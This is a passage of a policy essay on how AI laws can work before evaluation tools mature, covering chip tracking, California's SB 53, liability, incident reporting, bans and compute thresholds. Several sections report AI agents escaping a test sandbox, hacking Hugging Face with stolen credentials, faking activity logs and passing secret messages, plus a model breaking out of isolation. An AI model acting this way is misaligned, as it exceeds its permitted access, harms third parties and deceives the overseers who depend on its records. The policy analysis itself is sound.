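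Casper and colleagues therefore separate "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with a system, from "process" rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these rules produce the understanding. Mistakes in process rules also do little harm, since a company wrongly covered by a registration rule only does some unnecessary paperwork.

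They list fifteen goals for such rules. Developers would register their most advanced systems, report on their own risk assessments, commission an independent one and report serious incidents. Courts could compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, because an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury. A duty to document takes away that option, and a company that has recorded a danger has a strong reason to deal with it. Missing tools still limit some of the goals. An independent assessment can be no better than the tests the assessor can run, and labelling AI-generated content depends partly on watermarks.

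In February 2025 they checked seven jurisdictions against the list. The EU fully met nine of the goals. China, South Korea and Brazil met three each, and Canada, the UK and the US met only one, by having a government AI institute. No jurisdiction fully required independent risk assessments. The comparison overstates Brazil's score because it treats a bill that only the Brazilian Senate had passed as enacted. It is also out of date for the US, where California's SB 53 now requires incident reports, and it counts rules without measuring their results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), most governance frameworks of this kind were too new for anyone to judge yet whether they made AI safer.

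Casper and colleagues were particularly critical of *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors. They thought its milestones were too vague to tell when they had been reached, and objected that the article did not list five co-authors' company ties. In July 2025 Bommasani and a slightly larger group published a more specific programme in *Science* and listed their outside interests.

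The *Science* programme comes close to what Casper and colleagues want. It would have governments encourage testing before release, require large companies to disclose their safety practices to the public as well as to officials, and monitor harm after release. It would also give legal protection to outside researchers, who often have to break a model's safeguards to measure how easily people can misuse it. Doing so violates the usual terms of service and can lead to a ban or legal action. Arvind Narayanan, the critic of extinction estimates, is a co-author, so support for evidence-seeking rules extends beyond people who expect a catastrophe.

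The remaining disagreement is mostly about what should trigger the rules. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on computing power or cost, at least for process rules, while the *Science* group warns lawmakers not to rely on them absolutely.

### How a mandate could produce a tool

Disclosure produces knowledge, but a new safeguard or measuring device needs someone to spend money on it. Suppose a company could develop a required tool at a cost C. If it misses the deadline, it expects a penalty F with probability p. Leaving aside anything it could earn by selling the tool, the company gains by developing it only if

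C < p × F

Penalties, which may include losing the right to sell a product, raise F. A deadline sets the date from which p is above zero. Public research money lowers C. A mandate that makes every company buy the tool also assures demand, so a supplier can expect to recover its costs. This matters most for devices that customers would not choose to buy, such as one that reports on them.

AI chips are a good current example. The US restricts exports of its most powerful chips to China, and smugglers get round the restrictions. The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have some mechanism for checking that nobody has diverted them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one method. A trusted server in a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with cryptographic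 proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits the distance:

d ≤ c × t / 2

where d is the distance, c the speed of light (about 300,000 km per second) and t the time between sending the signal and receiving the reply. A reply after 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 km away.

Developers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips made by Nvidia, the leading supplier. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that the software update might cost less than $1 million, and that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year. These costs are tiny for a company of Nvidia's size. Nvidia worries that foreign customers may distrust chips that reveal their location. A law binding every American exporter removes the disadvantage of going first, but it doesn't bind Chinese competitors such as Huawei.

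The bill also brought out information that only companies held. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had instead said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But in December 2025, seven months after the bill appeared, Nvidia had announced a monitoring tool that could indicate which country a chip was in. Reuters reported in 2025 that Google was already tracking the chips in its own data centres.

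The bill probably revealed an existing ability more than it created one. Even so, the feasibility review that industry groups requested in July 2025, to be done before legislation, would have depended heavily on answers from companies that did not want the rule. Trade associations also wanted the technology validated at global scale before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this requirement a Catch-22, and it is hard to see who would deploy such a system worldwide without a mandate.

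### Where a mandate should fail

A law could fine developers for failing to prove that their models have no hidden objectives, but nobody knows how to prove this, and more behavioural testing would not do it. Research on models' internals may offer a way. Seth and Sankarapu cite a detector that caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers in realistic test scenarios, with false alarms on 1 percent of honest ones. It needed access to the model's internal activity, which independent testers working under current laws don't have. Requiring developers to give testers that access looks more useful than requiring the proof, though Seth and Sankarapu would start with voluntary arrangements.

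Without a reliable test, p falls towards zero, because a regulator can't enforce a penalty when nobody can show who failed. The Sixth Circuit's ruling on crash-test dummies is an example. The value of p also depends on what companies expect their rivals to do. A government can punish one company for missing a deadline, but if the whole industry misses it, the government will be tempted to postpone it. A company that expects its rivals to miss the deadline therefore has less reason to meet it.

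The third danger is that a poor imitation of the required tool could pass the check. Under the chip bill, officials could accept periodic audits instead of location signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that the draft does not settle what happens if users fake the signals.

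Tests of AI models have the same weakness. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that many benchmarks for harmlessness mostly measure a model's general capability, so a developer could improve its safety score just by building a more capable model. Seth and Sankarapu expect these stand-ins for safety to remain in use, because the next law is likely to copy whatever evidence the previous one accepted.

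### Funding the research instead

Ansari rates twenty hardware mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI computing, from ready to speculative, and warns governments not to legislate as if the unready ones existed. Ansari argues that unenforceable mandates damage a regulator's credibility, so governments should fund the research and not "legislate the outcome prematurely". This is right for some tools. For example, nobody has a working prototype of a chip that counts its own calculations in a way its owner can't tamper with. Developing one could take 18 months to four years, and it would then take about four more years for enough of the chips to come into use. If a law required them next year, companies would only learn to ignore deadlines.

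Only the chip companies can put such a counter into their chips, and governments can require it only while a few manufacturers dominate the market. Ansari expects that period to end between about 2032 and 2036. If governments only fund research, a prototype could be finished in time and still go unused because no company has to install it.

Nuclear test bans show how governments can combine the two approaches. When the US, the UK and the Soviet Union began negotiating in 1958, they had no reliable way to detect underground tests. In 1960 the US expanded Vela Uniform, a research programme on telling explosions from earthquakes. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which were easier to detect, but not underground. Better seismology helped make the comprehensive ban of 1996 possible, but that treaty has never entered into force because several countries, including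 the US, have not ratified it.

The Chip Security Act also works in stages. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to require security mechanisms, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". Because this clause limits the requirements to techniques that already exist, it protects the government's credibility but can't force anyone to invent new ones.

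The department must complete an assessment within two years before it can require stronger mechanisms, and it then "may" require them within two more years. According to Rehman, the 2025 draft allowed one year for the assessment and said "shall" instead of "may". The law therefore no longer guarantees demand, so a company deciding now whether to develop a stronger mechanism can't know that anyone will have to use it.

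## The view that many rules need no mature tools

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on the most advanced AI models without waiting for better tests or safeguards. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Officials have long checked similar duties in other industries. They don't need to measure a model to find out whether a company published a document, reported an event on time or sacked an employee who complained.

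Supporters of this approach agree on little else. The libertarian Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, praises California's SB 53 for leaving out rigid technical requirements and approval before release. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, see SB 53 as a first step towards later rules. Like Casper and colleagues, they want early law mainly to produce evidence.

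An accident in the summer of 2026 showed how these rules work in practice. According to OpenAI's account in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetches software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and reached the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test.

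### Liability for harm

An injured person can sue without any AI statute. In a negligence case the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and whether the lack of it caused the harm. A well-known formula for reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while nobody was on board. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner who skips a precaution is negligent if

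B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the size of the loss. Courts rarely put numbers into the formula, and Hand didn't need a technical standard for looking after barges.

In a suit over the Hugging Face hack, B would be the cost of cutting the sandbox's last link to the outside, or of watching it more closely. Hugging Face could work out L, the loss, from its own bills. A good evaluation would help a jury estimate P, the probability of harm, but the jury might manage without one, since Anthropic's model Mythos had already broken out of an isolated system in April when a researcher challenged it to.

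Causation is harder to prove. Hugging Face knew that something had attacked it, but the evidence of who was responsible was in OpenAI's records. The testing group METR later found that the agents (programs that pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions) had faked parts of their activity logs. When a person uses a model to cause harm, the victim also has to show that the model's help made a difference, which is difficult if the same information could be found with a web search.

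If legislators made developers strictly liable, victims would not have to argue about reasonable care, but they would still have to prove causation. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a draft in Congress called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Hugging Face case closely fits that description. A claim under such a law would depend mostly on trustworthy logs, so a duty to keep them would probably help victims more than a better benchmark would.

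### Publishing a safety policy

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. These duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2 percent of that.

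It is easy to check that the document exists, but whether anyone can check that a company follows it depends on what the company wrote. The California State Assembly noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer that promises to run a named test before each release can be caught skipping it, but it is hard to show that a developer broke a promise to "assess risks appropriately". The penalty therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguely. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in the frameworks among the choices that California still has to make.

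One clause of SB 53 works well without any technical tool. It requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development as models approached certain danger thresholds. A company can still do this under SB 53, but it must do so publicly if the promise was in its framework.

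Government staff still have to judge whether a framework is good. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. The office needs people who can understand these summaries. Michael Chen, a contributor to *Trust but Verify*, has since joined it, and a few such hires may matter more at this stage than a new measuring technique.

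### Reporting incidents

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If people are in imminent danger, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority such as the police. SB 53 defines these incidents mostly by the harm they cause. Stealing a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning the risk of a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Deception by a model is the only incident that developers must report before harm occurs. The model must have tricked its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

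Jonathan Snow, a state official, told a hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold". Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, that SB 53 also did not cover later disclosures about agents at Anthropic and Meta.

KQED attributes the gap partly to the exclusion of evaluations, but that is debatable. OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, but the agents also faked logs and left each other secret messages, which OpenAI presumably did not intend to elicit. The deception clause might therefore have applied if the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. There is no agreed way to measure that increase in risk, so this part of the reporting duty does depend on a missing tool.

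Most of the gap, though, resulted from lawmakers' choices. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm. Lawmakers could instead have required a report whenever a model enters someone else's computer system without permission. OpenAI would then have had to report the hack, and nobody would have had to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Such a rule would still depend on companies noticing what their models do, because the 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May, before the public learned of the hack in July.

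OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom's spokesperson said the law "was designed to be updated". However, the yearly review that SB 53 requires covers only its definitions of which models and developers it applies to, so changing what counts as an incident will take another bill.

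So far, SB 53 has produced published frameworks and a Cal OES channel for confidential reports. Outsiders can't tell how many reports have come in because the law exempts them from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) noted that even legislators and the governor may receive redacted copies. The first anonymised summaries are due from January 2027. New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) is due to take effect that same month. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said companies would have 72 hours to report an incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the RAISE Act, SB 53 and Illinois's S.B. 315 as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

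### Protecting employees who speak up

Whistleblower protection needs the least technology of all. An employee who reports a danger under SB 53 needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, not a test result. If a court finds that the report contributed to the employee's punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. Courts handle such questions in ordinary employment cases.

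SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments removed contractors, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how these changes narrowed the safeguards that critics had wanted. The section protects these employees if they go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or managers and colleagues with the power to act, but not if they talk to a journalist or an outside evaluator.

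These protections probably wouldn't have covered an engineer who maintained OpenAI's servers and noticed strange traffic in May. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations of SB 53, but since the state thinks OpenAI had no duty to report the hack, OpenAI's silence about it wouldn't have been a violation. The narrow definition of an incident therefore weakens the whistleblower rules too.

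### Examiners inside the companies

Much of what the public knows about the hack comes from outsiders whom OpenAI allowed to investigate. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reported in late August that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. Their investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

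Both leading American developers have since given outside evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access much like its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential material and request a delay in publication.

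Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers and can compare a bank's capital with a minimum ratio set in regulation, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and have no minimum standard to apply. But they can read logs, question engineers and notice things that no statute lists, all without waiting for mature evaluations. They are also well placed to find out which evaluations would be worth standardising.

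California came close to requiring outside audits. SB 1047 included annual third-party audits. In July 2025 SB 53 did too, but only from 2030, to give what the California State Assembly called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The final law dropped the audits and only requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators. The law firm ZwillGen lists audits and the ability to shut a model down among the stricter SB 1047 requirements that SB 53 left out. A shortage of auditors can explain the four-year delay, but not the later removal of the requirement. KQED's account, that the bill was softened to overcome industry resistance, fits better. In Congress, the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

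### Banning a use

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, often called "nudification" apps, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, little more than four months after the EU published the regulation. The same regulation postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late, but the EU went ahead with the ban even though it had no harmonised standard either.

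It could do so because much of the ban depends on purpose. Someone who uses any AI system to make such images breaks the law. So does a company that sells a system intended for making them, and an advertisement offering to undress people in photographs is good evidence of that intent. A prosecutor can prove purpose without testing how the model works.

A different test applies to general image generators, because their makers don't intend the abuse. A provider breaks the ban if the images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" against them. The regulation's recitals, which explain its articles, give examples such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Under the recitals, measures are adequate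 if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. The article itself is stricter and requires measures that "reliably prevent" them, but neither text gives a failure rate.

An official can show that an output is reproducible by typing the same request several times, so the ban should work against a generator that complies with a plain request. It will be harder to apply to one that refuses 99 times and then complies with a clever rewording. Testing for child abuse material also raises a legal problem, because a successful test produces an illegal image. Under the recitals, such testing is acceptable where national law provides a defence.

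### Approval before release

Approval depends on testing more than any other form of regulation does, because the regulator has to decide in advance whether a model is safe enough. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, and none had become law. The SAFE AI Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer. Schiff's bill would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Trahan's contains no binding federal safety standards.

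Under an approval rule, an inconclusive evaluation keeps the model off the market, so the developer bears the consequences of not having a good test. If the government only has the power to block, it presumably has to show that the model is dangerous, so an inconclusive evaluation allows the release. Someone who thinks a mistake could kill thousands of people may reasonably prefer an approval rule, even with poor tests. But the regulator is then relying on judgement rather than measurement, and developers will complain, as they could in June 2026, that nobody can tell them how to pass.

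A regulator could instead approve the procedure, by checking that the developer ran certain tests and gave outsiders access. That is feasible now. It would amount to a stricter version of SB 53's transparency report in which the regulator could refuse approval, but approval would not certify that the model is safe.

Approval before release would also have come too late for Hugging Face, because one of the models in the attack was a more capable system that OpenAI had not yet released. A rule that covered internal use would require testing even earlier, while the developer is still changing the model.

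### Chips, data centres and treaties

Governments can control the hardware instead of judging the model. Ansari rated twenty such mechanisms and lists eight as usable today in at least one form. The eight include cloud companies' billing records, customs data, power monitoring, export controls and cloud companies' ability to refuse a customer. Physical inspection is the only one of the eight that lets an outsider verify a claim about how someone is using chips.

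The usable mechanisms are often imprecise. Training the language model BLOOM drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, and Ansari found no published figure for how often power monitoring would mistake other heavy computing for AI. Records can also mislead. BLOOM needed about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which a developer could in theory present as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each, according to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites. Domestic officials can respond by demanding documents or sending inspectors, but a foreign government can't, so it needs stronger technical proof.

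Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 study led from Oxford, asked which agreements states could check. They made several worst-case assumptions, for example that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss, and that treaties may have to cover secret military uses. Even so, they found that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. States could also verify agreements to share specialised chips or knowledge of AI risks, provided that the sender accepts the danger of misuse.

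Agreements that regulate what data centres compute cannot be verified today, but Harack and colleagues think they could be after five years of serious effort. Their scheme includes special-purpose checking devices in data centres and a jointly inspected facility that could analyse sensitive material without revealing it. They rate joint detection of AI emergencies as "maybe" after the same effort. Rules on AI weapons would remain hard to check, for political as much as technical reasons.

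Ansari is less optimistic about the tools that a treaty would need most, such as counters that manufacturers would have to build into new chips. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because devices can be added to a data centre before companies replace their chips. But somebody has to start work on both kinds of tool, and a treaty that exists only on paper may not be enough to make that happen.

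### A pause on training

After the hack, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for slower development, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, did not call for a pause, because anyone can already download powerful models, many of them from abroad. Instead, he and legislators from New York and Illinois asked the companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

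What a pause needs depends on how it is defined. To enforce a ban on training runs above a certain size, officials have to know who is using large amounts of computing power, but they don't have to evaluate any model. Inside one country this looks manageable, since few companies train at that scale and their employees would know about a violation. Between countries, enforcement runs into the verification problem that Harack and colleagues expect to take five years to solve. The ban would also leave companies free to improve their existing models. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used for the original training, according to Ansari.

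A conditional pause needs evaluations as well. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on its model Astra after the model reached the company's own critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and tied the pause to stronger security controls. OpenAI had to test the model to know when to pause, and had to judge its security to know when to resume. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which would require an agreed measure of capability. Most of the bill's provisions would take effect after 18 months, which is not long to develop such a measure.

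The table orders the instruments from least to most dependent on technical tools. Bans and chip controls are the hardest to place. A ban on selling purpose-built nudification apps belongs near the top, and a treaty on data centres near the bottom.

| Instrument | What someone must establish | Who does it | Remaining dependence on tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | That a company punished an employee for a report | Courts | Almost none |
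| Incident reporting | That a defined event happened | Developer, then a state office | Monitoring that notices the event; a measure of risk if near misses count |
| Published safety policies | That the policy exists and the company follows it | Attorney General | Expertise to judge vague promises |
| Liability for harm | Lack of care (unless liability is strict) and causation | Courts | Reliable logs; some estimate of risk |
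| Bans on defined uses | Purpose, or inadequate safeguards | National authorities, the EU's AI Office | None for purpose; a test of safeguards for general systems |
| Outside examiners | What the company knew and did | METR and similar groups | Access first, then better evaluations |
| Chip and data centre controls | Where chips are and what they compute | Export officials, inspectors | Low for export controls; high for treaties |
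| Pause on training | That nobody is training above the limit | Governments | Verification hardware between countries; evaluations if the pause is conditional |
| Approval before release | That a model is safe enough | Regulator | A reliable test with a pass mark |

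## Can a law identify the dangerous models by measurement?

Even a law that only asks companies to publish a safety policy must define which companies it covers. The AI Act's rules on systemic risk, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all begin with the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. That number measures how much computing a developer used, not what the model can do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use it even though they call it "an imperfect proxy".

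### Why lawmakers count computing power

A developer has to know that a duty applies before it can comply, and some duties begin before the model exists, when nobody can test its abilities. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Companies reserve chips for a large training run well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before the main run starts.

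A trigger also has to be cheap to apply, because the developers it exempts have to apply it too. If a law covered only models that could help someone make a biological weapon, a small company would have to pay for an expert evaluation just to learn that it was exempt.

The trigger also has to be hard to game. If a law counted only a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, a developer could train a smaller model on more data and get about the same abilities. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so a single compute threshold covers both. A developer can still stay under it by using less compute, but that usually means a worse model.

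*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Governor Newsom's working group, adds that fairly authoritative measurement methods exist and that data centre operators may be able to confirm a developer's figure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stresses that the burden is low, because only a few companies can do training runs at the frontier (the most advanced level of the time), and they do so once or twice a year.

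### The current figures

| Instrument | Threshold in FLOP | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10²³ (the Commission's guideline, not the Act) | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
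| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Due to take effect January 2027 |

The European threshold dates from 2023, and Ansari notes that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. The leading models now use around 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That is about a hundred times the European threshold, or between six and seven doublings, which is consistent with Ansari's rate over three years.

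The threshold therefore covers more models each year. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* still described it as covering only models at or near the frontier, such as GPT-4o and Grok 4. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

The EU has not revised the figure. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher one to spare their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the number by itself, through a delegated act. The EU had just amended other parts of the Act, but the number is still 10²⁵ in the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, dated 27 July 2026. The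 Commission gained the power to enforce the duties six days later, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

Proposed international treaties differ far more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a compute threshold. One would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate them from 10²². Another would ban them above 10²⁵, and the remaining two above 10²⁷. Some of the difference reflects different aims, but the thousandfold range also suggests that evidence about where danger begins is limited.

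### Counting to 10²⁵

The Commission accepts two ways of estimating training compute. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak it achieves on average. Chips never reach their peak for long because they wait for data and for one another.

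Take 10,000 accelerators (chips specialised for AI) with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100, and 35 percent utilisation. Together they perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

Reaching 10²⁵ operations takes 10²⁵ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁸), or about 2.86 million seconds, or 33 days. The same machines would need 331 days to reach the American figure of 10²⁶. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the 33 days cost about $16 million, so a company doesn't have to be very large to cross the European threshold.

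The second method starts from the model. For a typical large language model,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six stands for the operations that each parameter needs per token: about two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the European threshold. Anyone can do this calculation because Meta published both numbers. Many developers don't, and outsiders then have to guess.

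The count is also less precise than it looks. The European Commission accepts any estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above it. This margin matters only for models near the threshold, and a provider that wants certainty can notify the Commission.

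### What belongs in the count

Deciding which operations count is harder than adding them up. Under the Commission's general rule, a provider should count all the computing that contributes to the model's abilities. Any further work by the same provider counts as development of the same model, so a company can't reset the total by calling an improved version a new product. SB 53 similarly adds the computing a developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total for the original training run.

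The rule becomes much looser when someone else does the fine-tuning. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the threshold, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning usually takes far less, so a company that fine-tunes another's model will almost never become its provider. Yet small modifications can matter a great deal for safety. In 2023, researchers removed most of the refusal training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 with one chip and less than $200.

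In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever succeeded. The Commission's treatment of synthetic data (training material that a model generates) suggests that failed attempts count toward a developer's computing total. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing for all 100. But it may leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as one that scores the attempts. Publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count either, because providers may be unable to tell it from other public text. A developer could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data before training on it, though competitors could then use the data too.

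Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "parent", leaves a larger gap. The Commission doesn't require providers to count the computing that trained the parent, so a student can gain many of the abilities of a model trained with 10²⁷ operations and still fall well below the 10²⁵ threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also applied to students distilled from a covered model, if the student's own computing cost more than $5 million.

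No law in the table counts computation spent when someone uses the model. A "reasoning" model gives better answers when it works on a problem for longer, but its training compute stays the same. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that none imposes any duty based on computation spent during use. It also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or enlarging a model that has already been trained. The Commission has closed some of these routes by requiring a provider that builds on existing parameters to count the computation used to produce them.

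*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) and Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, conclude that rules tied to the scale of the original training run no longer capture enough. This criticism is strongest against laws that count only that run. The Commission's guidelines and SB 53 count more than that, but the criticism still applies to them with respect to use.

### Capable models below the threshold

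In 2024 the Arc Institute in California and its partners released Evo, a model that reads and writes DNA the way a language model handles text. Training it took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, one five-hundredth of the European threshold and a fifth of the biological threshold in the 2023 executive order. In 2025 researchers used fine-tuned versions of Evo and its successor to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. The viruses don't harm people, but few models far above these thresholds have produced anything comparable.

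Lowering the EU's compute threshold would not bring Evo under the Act's systemic-risk rules, because they apply only to general-purpose models. The Commission's test is whether a model can generate language, or images or video from text, and its guidelines exclude a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP for the same reason. A legislature worried about biological design would need a separate trigger, such as the one in the 2023 order. It could also regulate the companies that make DNA to order, which would not require classifying models.

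Evo is a specialised tool, but capable general models can also fall below a computing threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With those active parameters, the formula above gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. A month later the company released R1, which it built from V3 with comparatively little extra computing. R1 matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models, on several mathematics and coding tests.

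In early 2025 a Stanford-led team went further with a model called s1. They took a 32-billion-parameter model that anyone could download and trained it on 1,000 questions with worked answers from a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which is at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. On competition mathematics, s1 beat o1-preview, an early version of o1, by up to 27 percent. The FLOP figure exaggerates how little computation a capable model needs, since the original model had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and the gain was in a narrow area. But under the one-third rule, the team would have no duties as a provider.

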